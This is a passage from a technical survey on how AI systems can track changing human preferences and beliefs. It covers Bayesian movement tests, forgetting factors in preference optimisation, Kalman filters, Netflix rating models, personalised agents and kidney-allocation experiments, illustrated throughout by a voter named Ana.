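The martingale property also gives a test that doesn't require knowing what evidence a person saw or what she should have concluded from it. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) defines the uncertainty of a credence p as p(1 − p), which is highest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1, and movement as the sum of the squared changes in credence. For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, over any period and for any kind of evidence. If her credence goes from p to q, movement minus the fall in uncertainty simplifies to (2p − 1)(p − q), which averages zero because q averages p.

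Ana's uncertainty before the team reports is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The two possible reports would affect her as follows.

| Report | Probability | New credence | Squared movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of suffering | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.110 | −0.023 |
| No signs of suffering | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.041 | 0.123 |
| Weighted average | | 0.30 | 0.067 | 0.067 |

A positive report would make her less certain because it would move her past the middle of the scale, but the averages match.

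Uncertainty cannot fall below zero, so Ana's expected movement over the rest of her life is at most 0.21. A single jump from 0.3 to 0.8 is a movement of 0.25, which is unremarkable because individual totals can exceed the average. But if she moved back and forth between 0.3 and 0.8, seventeen moves would total 4.25, and a Bayesian who starts at 0.3 has at most a 5% chance of moving that much. Augenblick and Rabin also prove a sharper bound, under which ten moves are enough to reach that 5% limit. We cannot tell from a single history that someone moved too little. For example, if a politician will win unless he commits a gaffe, a Bayesian observer may grow more confident by a tiny amount on each quiet day, with almost no movement in total.

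Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014 and updated their probabilities as often as they liked. The forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than their fall in uncertainty justified. This excess was partly a stable personal trait. Among people who made more forecasts than average, the correlation between excess movement in the first and second halves of the year was 0.71. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved about 5% too much, or about 1% without the smallest trades. An algorithm's predictions of baseball results during play moved about 7% too little.

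Excess movement means that beliefs tend to return towards 0.5, so the direction of people's next move is slightly predictable. A forecaster with average excess movement who says 0.8 will next say about 0.78, on average. The test does not show why people's beliefs move too much. Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019), in *Base-Rate Neglect*, model people who give too little weight to what they believed before, so their beliefs follow the latest news and never settle. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in an experiment and in betting and financial markets that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. If voters do the same, a model that assumes Bayes' rule will underestimate how much a trivial news story moves Ana and overestimate how much a major study does.

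Noise in people's answers also looks like excess movement. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that noise would have to be implausibly large to explain the forecasters' results, but those forecasters were making considered predictions about events that would soon be settled. Suppose Ana's answers vary at random around her real credence with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each repeat interview then adds about 0.02 to her measured movement, and ten add 0.2, nearly as much as a lifetime of learning should add. Whether chickens suffer may also never be settled in Ana's lifetime, so her uncertainty may fall too little to offset much of the movement.

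The test relies on the fixed scale of credences, from 0 to 1, so a developer cannot run it on Ana's choices or on the scores in a preference model. Augenblick and Rabin prove that if an estimated quantity could take any value, any sequence of revisions to the estimate could be very likely for some Bayesian. The weight Ana puts on animals is such a quantity, so somebody would have to ask her for credences as well as choices.

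### Arguments, new considerations and moral theories

Bayes' rule describes someone who receives evidence and already sees everything that follows from her beliefs. People who think about abortion or capital punishment often have the facts but haven't worked out what their beliefs imply. *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil, 2024) includes an invented dialogue between a chatbot and a woman who opposes abortion because all humans have a right to life. The chatbot asks whether she supports the death penalty, and she says she does. Once she sees the conflict, she might decide that all humans have a right to life except those who take the life of another. She has learned no new fact about abortion or executions, and an ideal Bayesian would have noticed the conflict before the chatbot asked.

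An observer who notices such a conflict before she does can predict that she will revise something, but not what. She could equally well have kept her principle and turned against the death penalty. A fitted model should therefore predict that linked answers will change together after an argument, and it needs a record of which arguments the person has met. If the record covers only news and studies, the model will classify her revision as noise or preference drift.

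People can also start to care about a feature of their options that they had ignored. *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change* (Dietrich and List, 2009) criticises standard rational choice theory for attributing every change of preference between options to new information, which leaves out changes that come from experience or from a shift in a person's psychology. *Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List, 2010) proposes that a person's preferences depend on which properties of the options are "motivationally salient" to her, meaning the ones she focuses on when forming those preferences. Her ranking of combinations of properties stays fixed.

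Dietrich and List give the example of someone choosing between cakes. She ranks cakes that are both sweet and healthy first, then those that are only healthy, then those that are only sweet, then those that are neither. While she thinks only about sweetness, she prefers a sweet, unhealthy cake to a healthy one that isn't sweet. When she also considers health, she prefers the healthy cake. Her ranking of the combinations hasn't changed, and she need not have learned anything about either cake. Dietrich and List argue that Bayesian learning cannot generally explain such reversals, because it would require her to have given every relevant outcome some probability in advance, and she may not have been aware of some of them.

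The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz compares the proposal to multi-attribute utility theory, a standard method that already treats options as bundles of properties. Dietrich and List add that the set of properties that count can change. This makes the model so flexible that one might suspect it could explain anything. They reply that it makes testable predictions once an analyst specifies which situations make which properties salient, or merely limits how many can be salient at once. With at most three salient properties, for instance, a person can sort her options into no more than eight levels of preference.

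Suppose Ana had once voted without thinking about animals. The difference between her scores would have been −2, the cost of the rules, and she would have chosen them 12% of the time. Hearing her first debate about battery farms could then have raised this to 31%, even if her credence that chickens suffer stayed at 0.3. A model fitted to her earlier votes could not have predicted the change, because someone who would put a weight of 40 on animals once she thought about them would have voted exactly the same way. The change may also reverse if Ana reads only about prices on the next ballot paper. A developer therefore needs to record what each ballot or question made people think about. The only evidence of how Ana would respond to a consideration she has never encountered comes from other people who have encountered it.

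Ana may also be unsure which moral theory is right. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues point to recent philosophers who would judge an option by combining its evaluations under several ethical theories. Suppose one theory gives animals a weight of 10 and another gives them none, and Ana's credence in the first is 0.4. If she averages the two weights by credence, her own weight is 4. If an argument then raises that credence to 0.8, her weight becomes 8, and she chooses the welfare rules 60% of the time even if her credence that chickens suffer is still only 0.3. This is preference drift because none of her factual beliefs has changed, even though she changed her weight by reasoning.

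If Ana treats moral arguments as Bayesian evidence, the martingale property applies to her weight as well. Her expected future weight is 4, and her actual weight can never exceed 10. This would usefully constrain a model, but it rests on two doubtful assumptions. The first is that the two theories measure value on the same scale, so that averaging them makes sense. The second is that moral arguments have likelihood ratios. It is fairly clear what it means for a brain scan result to be likelier if chickens suffer, but much less clear how likely a clever argument for animal rights would be if animals had no rights, since philosophers also produce clever arguments for false views.

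### Why open minds can stay apart

A developer might hope to predict Ana's eventual view from other people's if everyone started with some credence in the truth and saw the same evidence. Two classic results encourage this hope. Leonard Savage argued in 1954 that a Bayesian who gives the truth some credence will eventually learn it, as long as the evidence is informative. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that if two people agree about which events have zero probability, they will eventually make the same predictions about future observations.

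Acemoglu and colleagues point out that two people can agree on what they will observe but disagree on what it means. If inspectors find radioactive residue at three sites in a country, they may suspect a secret weapons programme, but if they find it everywhere, they will start to suspect their instruments. Anyone who is unsure how to read the evidence has to learn that while also learning about the world, and the evidence may not be enough for both.

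Acemoglu and colleagues show with an example that even slight doubts about the evidence can keep two people's beliefs apart. Suppose Ana starts with a credence of 1/3 that chickens suffer, and her neighbour Ben with 2/3. If chickens suffer, Ana expects almost exactly 70% of studies to find signs of it, and Ben expects almost exactly 75%. If chickens don't suffer, the neighbours expect those shares of studies to find no signs. Each also sees a tiny chance that the studies are worthless, in which case any share of positive results is equally likely. After thousands of studies, 70% have found signs of suffering. Ana is now practically certain that chickens suffer. Ben would expect 75% from good studies, so he decides these are worthless and stays at 2/3. Whatever share of the studies is positive, the neighbours end up at least 1/3 apart. Yet before the first study appears, each is nearly certain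 that they will learn the truth and that the other will not.

The example works only if the neighbours have very sharp expectations and see far more studies of chickens than anyone will ever run. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that for every standard model of learning, some equally slight doubt would produce lasting disagreement, but that other kinds of slight doubt would not. For instance, if each neighbour's expectations followed a normal distribution, which makes small differences from the expected share fairly likely and large ones extremely unlikely, their disagreement would shrink to almost nothing as their doubts did. When doubts are small, people's views can also stay very close for a long time before they separate, so agreement in ten years of data does not guarantee agreement later. In politics and ethics, the doubts are rarely small. People disagree openly about which studies, experts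 and intuitions to trust, so lasting disagreement there doesn't depend on such mathematical details.

John Bullock, a political scientist, applies the same point to party supporters. Bayesians need not converge as they learn, so Bullock concludes that disagreement among partisans is never clear evidence of bias, although commentators often say that partisans who fail to converge must be biased. He adds that most partisans are not Bayesians, but that their reactions to new information are surprisingly close to the Bayesian ideal. A developer therefore shouldn't classify Ana as closed-minded just because a report changed her neighbours' views but not hers.

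A developer should not predict one person's reaction to a report from other people's reactions without some evidence of how that person reads such reports. In practice, this evidence is a record of how she responded to earlier ones. The test in which two people swap sides between two dates has the same problem, because Deb and Renou assume that both people start with the same credence and interpret the shared evidence in the same way. If Ana trusts a study that Ben thinks the poultry industry paid for, they can read the same newspaper and swap sides even though neither has changed what they want.

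## Algorithms that track changing preferences

An assistant may have to predict a person's next choice before anyone knows why their earlier choices changed. Researchers have mostly approached this problem in two ways. Some algorithms give recent choices more weight than old ones, so that the estimate follows the person's preferences as they drift. Others assume that the person's preferences are fixed but that the person is still learning what they are. If a man discovers coffee after a lifetime of drinking tea, an algorithm of the first kind will give his tea choices less and less weight, while one of the second kind will keep them as a record of what he chose before he had tried anything else.

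### Giving old choices less weight

The simplest way to discount older choices is with a forgetting factor, a number γ between 0 and 1. When the computer fits the preference model, it multiplies each choice's −log p by γ once for every later choice. If γ is 0.9, the latest choice counts in full, one made ten choices earlier counts 0.35, and one made fifty choices earlier counts about 0.005. Over a long history the weights add up to about 1 / (1 − γ), which is 10 here, so the model is fitted to the equivalent of about ten fully weighted choices. Setting γ to 1 gives the static model.

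Suppose Ana made 100 choices before her preferences changed and has made 20 since. Her chance of picking the welfare rules is now 0.77, but a static model estimates it at about 0.39. With forgetting at γ = 0.9, the estimate averages about 0.71. However, it depends mainly on so few recent choices that it is typically off by about 0.10, however long her preferences stay the same. If they had never changed, the static model's typical error after 120 choices would have been 0.04, and forgetting would have raised it to 0.11.

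Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, apply a forgetting factor to language models. They start from direct preference optimisation, which trains an assistant on people's comparisons without building a separate preference model first. In this method, a reply's score is

τ × log(probability under the new model / probability under the original model)

where τ controls how closely the new model must stay to the original. Training therefore raises a reply's score by making the assistant more likely to give it. If h is the score of the chosen reply minus the score of the rejected one, and σ is the logistic function, Son and colleagues minimise

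−Σ γ^(T − t − 1) × log σ(h)

where t is the date of a comparison, T is the present, and the sum runs over all comparisons.

They also prove a bound on the method's regret, meaning the reward the trained model loses compared with the best model for people's present preferences. Preferences may change at any time and in any way, as long as the total distance travelled by the model's d parameters stays within a known budget B. If γ = 1 − √(B / dT), the regret after n comparisons is at most on the order of d × √B × n^(−1/4). Halving this bound takes sixteen times as much data, compared with four times for the usual bound for fixed preferences. If B grows as fast as the square root of n, the bound stops shrinking. The proof covers only a simple class of models and requires comparisons from every date. A developer would also have to know B in advance, which seems unlikely with real people.

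In their first test, Son and colleagues simulated 100 dates with 20 comparisons each. The eight true parameters stayed constant for the first third of the time, rotated during the second third and then stayed constant again. They moved a total distance of about 3.1, so the formula gives a recommended γ of about 0.94, or a memory of sixteen dates. Any γ from 0.5 to 0.9 gave about the same final accuracy. A sliding window, which ignores everything before a cut-off date, eventually did about as well.

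The researchers then trained Llama 2, a language model from 2023, on data that came partly from people. One test used real survey answers from different countries but simulated the drift by gradually moving the preferred answers from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. The discounting method predicted more than 60% of the final preferences correctly, compared with about 55% for standard methods. Adding the date to each prompt barely helped.

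In another test, one automatic scoring model labelled the comparisons up to a certain date and a different one labelled the rest. Discounting beat standard training by as much as 20 percentage points when the switch was recent and the two models' labels differed on nearly every comparison. When the labels differed on 70% of comparisons or fewer, discounting did no better. A third test used a γ calculated from the date of the switch, which gave every comparison from before that date less than a hundredth of the latest one's weight. A developer who knew the date could simply have deleted the older comparisons instead.

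The formula doesn't depend on why preferences changed, so it works equally well for preference drift and for a lasting change of belief, as long as the latest preferences are the right ones to follow. But a passing mood will also move the estimate, which will take just as long to move back.

### How quickly to forget

The Kalman filter, a standard tool in navigation and control engineering, gives an exact answer to how fast a system should forget in a simple case. Suppose we want to track one number, how much more Ana wants the welfare rules than cheaper food. Between one choice and the next, this number moves by a random amount with variance q, the drift variance. Each choice gives a reading of it with a random error of variance r, the noise variance. The filter then applies the rule

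new estimate = old estimate + K × (reading − old estimate)

K is the gain, the share of each surprise that the filter adds to its estimate. If P is the variance of the filter's error just before a reading, the best gain is P / (P + r). The reading reduces the variance to (1 − K) × P, and drift then adds q. Eventually these two effects balance, and P² = q × (P + r).

With a noise variance of 1 and a drift variance of 0.01, P settles at 0.105 and the gain K at 0.095. Each new reading multiplies the weight of all earlier ones by 1 − K, so the filter behaves like a forgetting factor of about 0.90, with a memory of 1 / K, or about ten choices. Raising the drift variance to 0.25 increases the gain to 0.39 and shortens the memory to fewer than three choices.

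Developers rarely know the drift variance, so they risk using the wrong gain. The table gives the variance of the error remaining after each reading when the gain is fixed at one of these two values.

| True drift variance | Gain of 0.10 | Gain of 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 1.18 | 0.39 |

When preferences move quickly, the low gain gives an error variance above 1, which is worse than relying on the latest reading alone. When they barely move, the high gain more than doubles the error variance. A long enough record can reveal the mistake. If the gain is too low, the filter's errors tend to have the same sign several times in a row because the estimate lags behind, whereas if it is too high, they tend to alternate in sign.

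We learn less from Ana's choices than from these readings. A yes-or-no choice by someone who is evenly torn is about as informative as a reading with a noise variance of 4, and a choice by someone with a clear favourite is even less so. With a drift variance of 0.01, a noise variance of 4 halves the gain to about 0.05 and lengthens the memory to about twenty choices, or a decade if Ana votes on food policy twice a year.

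Many systems forget without any explicit forgetting factor because they learn with a constant step size. An ordinary average moves by 1/n of the gap when the nth reading arrives, so after a thousand readings it hardly moves at all. A constant step keeps it moving. For choices, the rule is

new score difference = old score difference + α × (choice − predicted probability)

where α is the step size and the choice counts as 1 for the welfare rules and 0 for cheaper food. If the current difference is −0.8, the model predicts the rules with probability 0.31. Should Ana pick them, a step size of 0.5 raises the difference to −0.46.

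*PREFER* (Roy, Capponi and Goyal, 2026) uses small updates of this sort in a system that summarises product reviews. The system gives each user a set of weights, adding up to 1, on aspects such as durability and ease of use. When a user rates a summary above their usual rating, the system raises the weights on the aspects that the summary emphasised, and when the rating is below usual, it lowers them. Roy and colleagues measure drift by adding up the size of every change in the true weights, so moving a fifth of the total weight from durability to price counts as 0.4, whether it happens overnight or over a year. They used real Amazon reviews but simulated the feedback that drives the updates. In a separate study, human judges preferred summaries written for a particular shopper's situation to generic ones in 69.9% of comparisons, which is evidence for personalisation but not for tracking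 drift.

### Why forgetting hurt on Netflix

Old data can still improve predictions after people change, although many researchers in this area treat such data as a nuisance. In *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* (2009), Yehuda Koren used more than 100 million dated film ratings by Netflix customers to test giving older ratings exponentially less weight, at various rates. Predictions improved as he slowed this decay, and they were best with no decay. The ratings came from real people and reflect whatever changes occurred over several years, so this finding deserves more weight than any simulation.

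Customers' tastes changed in that time, but Koren argued that people still liked much of what they had liked before, and that old ratings also helped to show which customers and which films were similar. Most customers had rated so few films that the model needed their old ratings too. The Kalman filter does not use old data to find similarities between people or films, because it tracks one person using only that person's readings.

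Koren kept every rating at full weight and instead let parts of the model depend on the date. In outline, his model predicts a rating as

overall average + customer's generosity (t) + film's popularity (t) + match between customer's tastes (t) and film's features

The model allows a customer's tendency to give high or low ratings to drift over the years and also to jump on a single day, perhaps because the customer was in a bad mood or somebody else in the household was using the account. It also allows a film's popularity to vary from one period of several weeks to the next, and customers' tastes to drift, while the features of the films stay fixed. The model therefore attributes some changes to noise and context, some to how people use the rating scale, and the rest to preference drift. It predicted ratings better than the same kind of model without dates.

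Koren's result and those of Son and colleagues are compatible. In the tests where discounting won easily, most preferences reversed and few comparisons came from after the reversal. Netflix customers' preferences changed much less. For someone like Ana, Koren's approach seems the better starting point, because her old votes still show how she responds to food prices even if they are misleading about animals.

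### Sudden switches

A filter with a constant gain treats change as gradual and steady, but some people's preferences change abruptly and then stay the same for years. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) look for the explanation of someone's behaviour that needs the fewest switches between reward functions. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the record. It finds the longest final stretch that a single reward function can explain, places a switch where that stretch begins, and repeats the search on what remains. Shehab and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds an explanation with the fewest possible switches in a reasonable amount of computing time.

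The proof assumes that the observer knows exactly how likely the agent is to take each action in each situation at each moment. Estimating those probabilities from behaviour takes a great deal of data. In the test, a simulated agent walked around a grid of 25 squares for 50 steps, and its reward function switched five times. The algorithm needed eight million repetitions of the walk to find all five switches reliably. With one million it found 3.5 on average, and with 200,000 only about one. It tended to miss switches but did not report false ones.

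Each repetition contained the same switches at the same moments, and we can't get data like that from a person's life. The method also assumes that the agent plans ahead knowing exactly how its rewards will change, as if Ana had known in January that she would care more about animals in June. An analyst who already suspects a particular change on a given date needs far less data. In the earlier example of a possible change at New Year, twenty of Ana's votes were enough.

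### Noticing that something has changed

A system can adapt only if it sees some evidence of the change, and sometimes it doesn't look for that evidence because it is already confident. An assistant that is sure its user wants Coke will bring Coke without asking. If the user now prefers Sprite, the assistant won't find out unless the user tells it.

In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) consider an assistant that asks questions only when it is unsure and gets no feedback after it acts. They prove that its expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to the number of tasks, even if the user's preferences switch only once, because its records look the same whether or not the switch has happened. If the user instead corrects mistakes and the assistant updates at once, each switch causes at most one mistake. For example, if the user's preferences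 switch halfway through 1,000 tasks, the assistant without corrections could make 500 mistakes, while the one with corrections would make at most one.

Asking beforehand helps with gaps in what the assistant knows. Suppose a fraction g of tasks are ambiguous and the assistant asks k questions about each, where each question has m possible answers and divides the chance of error by m. With K switches and prompt corrections, the total number of mistakes is then of the order of

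K + g × T / m^k

If 200 of the 1,000 tasks are ambiguous, three well-chosen yes-or-no questions about each reduce the second term to 200 / 8, or 25.

These results depend on some generous assumptions. An assistant could also detect a switch by occasionally asking about things it thought it knew, but the theorem doesn't allow such questions. The guarantee of one mistake per switch also requires every correction to be accurate and complete, and Ana's choices are too noisy to meet that requirement. An assistant that revised its view of her after every surprise in the first period would always have predicted that she would repeat her last choice, and it would have been wrong 43% of the time. An assistant that always predicted she would choose the cheaper food would have been wrong only 31% of the time.

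Liang and colleagues tested four agents on 40 simulated users of a household robot and 20 simulated online shoppers. Language models played the users, but fixed rules judged the shoppers' purchases. Each agent learned one set of preferences and was tested without help, then learned again after the preferences changed and was tested again. The agents' success rates, in per cent, were as follows.

| Agent | Household, before change | Household, after change | Shopping, before change | Shopping, after change |
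|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Questions before acting | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Corrections after acting | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Both | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

In the household tasks, the agent that could only ask questions ended up doing worse than the agent with no memory. It had stopped asking because its notes appeared to contain the answers already. In the shopping tasks, the same agent improved after preferences changed, so relying on questions does not always prevent an agent from adapting. However, it still did worse than the agents that received corrections.

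The researchers built preference drift into the experiment by replacing each user's profile with a new one. The agents could also record some effects of context, such as a user's preference for herbal tea when drowsy. The simulated users reliably corrected mistakes, whereas real people often ignore small ones.

### Forgetting only what has gone stale

A single forgetting factor discards good knowledge along with bad. Someone who used to want short answers and now wants detailed ones probably still wants them to be accurate. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, therefore propose a system that forgets selectively. It picks one of several possible replies to show a user and sees the user's rating of that reply only. To choose, it gives each reply the value

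predicted rating + constant × recent error × uncertainty

Recent error is a running average of the system's prediction errors for each user, so the system experiments mostly on users whose behaviour it has recently predicted badly. Uncertainty is high for replies with features the system has rarely encountered.

In most systems of this kind, uncertainty about a feature can only shrink as data accumulate. PEARL raises it again whenever a prediction error exceeds the user's running average. The increase is proportional to the square of the error and applies only in the direction of the features of the reply that was mispredicted. Uniform discounting raises uncertainty in every direction, so if preferences change along only s of d directions, it adds roughly d / s times as much uncertainty as necessary. With 128 directions, five of which have changed, it adds about 25 times as much as necessary.

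Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested this on PRISM, a set of human ratings in which 1,500 people scored replies from 21 language models. They simulated drift by inverting some users' ratings after the initial training, so that a user's favourite reply became their least favourite. With half of the users inverted, the replies PEARL chose had an average rating of 0.641 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same system without selective forgetting scored 0.616, and one that always chose the reply with the highest predicted rating scored 0.601. Uniform discounting scored 0.614 when mild and 0.581 when stronger, the best sliding window scored 0.560, and random choice scored 0.542. When nobody's preferences changed, PEARL's ability to adapt barely lowered its score. A model that never updated did worse than random choice once three-quarters of users had their ratings inverted.

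The test doesn't match the problem PEARL is meant to solve, because it inverted either all of a user's ratings or none, so no user kept some preferences and changed others. The scores also come from ten passes over the same interactions, which no real user would repeat ten times. After one pass, PEARL was slightly behind the system that never experimented if a quarter of users had changed, level with it if half had, and clearly ahead only if three-quarters had. When preferences changed over several passes and then settled, selective forgetting added just 0.002 to the final score.

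The theoretical guarantee is also weaker than it might appear. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy's bound on the system's total loss includes a term for users who stay the same, and this term grows steadily unless the system predicts those users almost perfectly. Yet they describe the loss as growing with the number of users who change, not with the number of users overall.

With selective forgetting, the system would become less sure of how Ana regards animals but keep what it learned from her votes about how she regards prices. It cannot do this from a surprising vote if every ballot sets animal welfare rules against cheaper food, because a change in either preference could explain the vote. It would also need to observe choices in which prices vary and animals play no part.

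### People who are still learning what they like

All the methods described so far treat a person's latest choices as the best evidence of what they want. That is a mistake if the person is experimenting. Someone who orders a different dish on each visit to a new restaurant may just be finding out which ones they like.

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Lawrence Chan and colleagues, 2019) studies how a robot can help a person who is still learning what they like. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a player faces a row of slot machines with unknown average payoffs and has to learn which is best by trying them. In the assistive version, the person indicates which machine they want, and a robot decides which one to play. The person experiences the payoff, but the robot sees only the person's choices and has to infer from them how much the person enjoyed each result.

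Chan and colleagues found that a person who would do better alone is not always easier to help. One poor strategy for playing alone is to stay with a machine after a win and switch after a loss. With two machines that pay out 80% and 40% of the time, a player using this strategy spends a quarter of the time on the worse machine and wins 70% of the time. But each choice reveals whether the previous play was a win. A robot with an accurate model of the strategy can therefore keep a full record of the results, settle on the better machine and raise the success rate towards 80%. A more sophisticated player who sometimes stays after a loss, for good reasons, reveals less about each result. Chan and colleagues tested their theory on simulated players.

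*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) extends the idea to people who must also learn what their actions lead to. In its simplest example, one action usually produces an apple, another usually produces a banana, and an observer wants to know which fruit the person prefers. If the person already knows the odds, their choices reveal their preference only to the extent that the odds differ between the actions, and reveal nothing if each action is equally likely to produce either fruit. A learner who doesn't know the odds still reveals something in that case, because they tend to repeat an action that gave them the fruit they like. Suppose they repeat an action 73% of the time after getting the fruit they prefer and 27% of the time after getting the other. Someone who prefers apples is then 2.7 times as likely to repeat an action that produced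 an apple as someone who prefers bananas.

Giles and Chan checked this in larger simulations. In one environment, they designed four reward functions that lead an experienced agent to behave identically. An observer therefore could not identify the correct one by watching the experienced agent, but could by watching a learner, and became nearly certain after enough runs. In a five-by-five grid with 25 candidate reward functions, learners revealed more than experienced agents when both chose noisily, but less when both chose precisely.

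Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, infer rewards from the size of each change in behaviour. Their learner follows a common rule in which

change in behaviour = learning rate × reward × gradient

where the gradient is the direction that makes the last action more likely. An observer who knows the rule and can measure the change can work backwards to the reward. To estimate how the learner was behaving at a given time, Sivakumar and colleagues pool 15 consecutive attempts. This involves the same trade-off as a forgetting factor, since a larger pool reduces noise but mixes together behaviour from different stages of learning.

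The method was tested on a simulated agent learning to cross a grid of 49 squares. A new agent trained on the inferred rewards earned an average of 57.8, about the same as the 57.5 earned by an agent trained on the true ones. The first 750 of the learner's 5,000 attempts were enough to show the rough shape of the reward function, so the observer did not have to wait for the learner to become an expert.

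### Assuming the wrong learning rule

These methods infer preferences from how people react to experience, so a wrong assumption about those reactions can badly mislead an observer. Suppose a woman has an excellent meal but tries a different restaurant the next week out of curiosity. An observer who assumes that people return to what they enjoy will conclude that she disliked the meal. This is a small version of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of telling a preference from its opposite.

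Giles and Chan measured how much inference suffers when the observer is wrong about whether a person is learning. They used a grid of 25 candidate reward functions, so a guess gives the true one a probability of 4%. When the observer treated a learner as someone whose behaviour was fixed, the probability was still barely above 4% after 181 runs. Treating someone whose behaviour was fixed as a learner was about as harmful. The earliest runs misled the observer most, because a beginner behaves least like an expert, and the inference improved as the learner settled down. This supports the common practice of letting people get used to a task before recording their choices.

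Smaller mistakes did less harm. Giles and Chan gave the simulated learner a parameter, from 0 to 1, that set how much it judged actions by the rewards that eventually followed rather than by its own predictions of them. When the true value was 0.5, an observer who assumed any value from 0 to 0.8 still gave the correct reward function a probability of at least 20%. Knowing that someone is learning therefore seems to matter more than knowing exactly how they learn. But these simulated learners all used closely related methods, and people may learn in some other way.

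Sivakumar and colleagues always assumed the right learning rule, but they did test an observer that assumed the wrong size of neural network. Modest errors made no difference, while doubling the number of units cut the new agent's average reward from 57.8 to 46.9. Their formula implies that if the observer's learning rate were wrong by a constant factor, all the inferred rewards would be too large or too small by the same factor, and their order would not change. If people learn more slowly as they gain experience and the observer assumes a constant rate, the observer will underestimate how much the things they encountered late matter to them.

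The assumption also fails when preferences really change. A model of learning with fixed preferences has to treat every change in behaviour as discovery, so it keeps using a person's old choices as evidence of what they want now, even after their preferences have changed. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, describes algorithms for estimating a utility function that changes while the agent is still learning to maximise it. In his main example, an adversary's radar, the observer sees the settings the radar tries and also has noisy estimates of which adjustments would improve its performance, which are not available when observing people's choices.

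A more basic difficulty for moral and political questions is that the learner in these models receives a payoff after each choice. A diner finds out within minutes whether he likes the dish. Ana can vote for stricter welfare rules for twenty years without any experience showing her whether she was right about chickens. If she is discovering what she values, she is doing it through argument and reflection, which none of these learning rules describes.

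The choices of someone who is discovering fixed tastes should change less as they gain experience, while the choices of someone whose tastes are drifting need not. Telling the two apart would require records of real people facing the same choices many times, but apart from Koren's ratings, every test of change described here simulated the change, the people or both.

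## Experiments that put the same moral choice to the same people again

Two studies of kidney allocation provide such records for a moral choice. More patients need a kidney than there are donors, so someone has to decide who goes first, and researchers asked members of the public to make that decision repeatedly. Each case stated the relevant facts about two invented patients, so a changed answer was unlikely to come from learning something new about them, the way Ana might learn something new about chickens. It more likely came from a change in how much weight the person gave each fact, from the context, or from noise.

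### The same patients, ten times in two weeks

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to complete ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 pairs of patients in each. In the larger of their two experiments, the patients differed in years of life they would gain, number of elderly dependents, time spent waiting, hours they could work afterwards, and weight. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their features reordered to make the pairs harder to recognise. The researchers analysed the 52 of 82 recruits who answered at least half of the questions. The smaller experiment, with four features, had 19 such people out of 30.

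For each repeated pair, the researchers measured a person's stability as the share of occasions on which they chose the patient they favoured more often. In the larger experiment, average stability was at least 99% on three pairs about which nearly everyone agreed, and between 86% and 88% on three controversial pairs. Boerstler and colleagues say in their summary that people changed their answers to controversial cases about 10–18% of the time, though their results for individual cases lie between 10% and 14%. Individual participants varied widely. On each controversial pair, between 15 and 23 never changed their answer, while three or four were split almost evenly.

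The percentages understate how often people contradict themselves. If someone gives their usual answer 86% of the time, two of their answers picked at random will differ 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). Someone who tossed a coin on all 20 occasions would give their more frequent answer about 59% of the time on average, rather than 50%, because the tosses would usually favour one patient by luck.

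Carelessness does not seem to explain the changes well. Participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases. They also took longer when they departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds on one controversial pair, compared with 9.1 seconds when they kept to it. The number of differences between the patients did not explain much either, since people were 99% stable on one pair that differed in five features and 86% stable on another pair that also differed in five.

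The closeness of a choice was a better predictor of whether people would change their answers. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices and found that people changed their answers more when the model gave the two patients similar scores. On the controversial pairs, the rank correlation between the gap in scores and stability was 0.54. But under the Bradley–Terry model, even a person with completely fixed preferences would show this pattern, because choices become less predictable as the scores get closer.

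A developer can't avoid the problem by asking only easy questions. Boerstler and colleagues point out that close decisions reveal the most about how a person weighs one feature against another. They add that some participants may have been indifferent between the patients, in which case choosing one on Monday and the other on Tuesday is consistent.

The researchers also compared whole sessions. They trained a separate model on each session's answers, used the models to predict choices between all possible pairs of patients, and counted how often two models' predictions matched.

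| Models compared | Smaller experiment | Larger experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Simulated person who always follows one rule | 88.3% | 88.6% |
| Different people | 75.2% | 73.4% |

The simulated person never changes, but models of different sessions still disagree about 12% of the time because 60 answers are too few to determine the rule exactly. A perfectly consistent person would therefore show more than half as much disagreement between sessions as the real participants did.

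The remaining gap does not establish that people change how they decide from one session to the next, as Boerstler and colleagues conclude, because their simulated person never makes a noisy choice. Someone with fixed weights who chose inconsistently when the options were close would also score below 88%. The researchers were also surprised that people agreed with themselves only slightly more than with strangers, but this comparison is uneven. The models used to compare different people drew on all of each person's sessions, so they had less estimation error.

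### A larger group over fewer sessions

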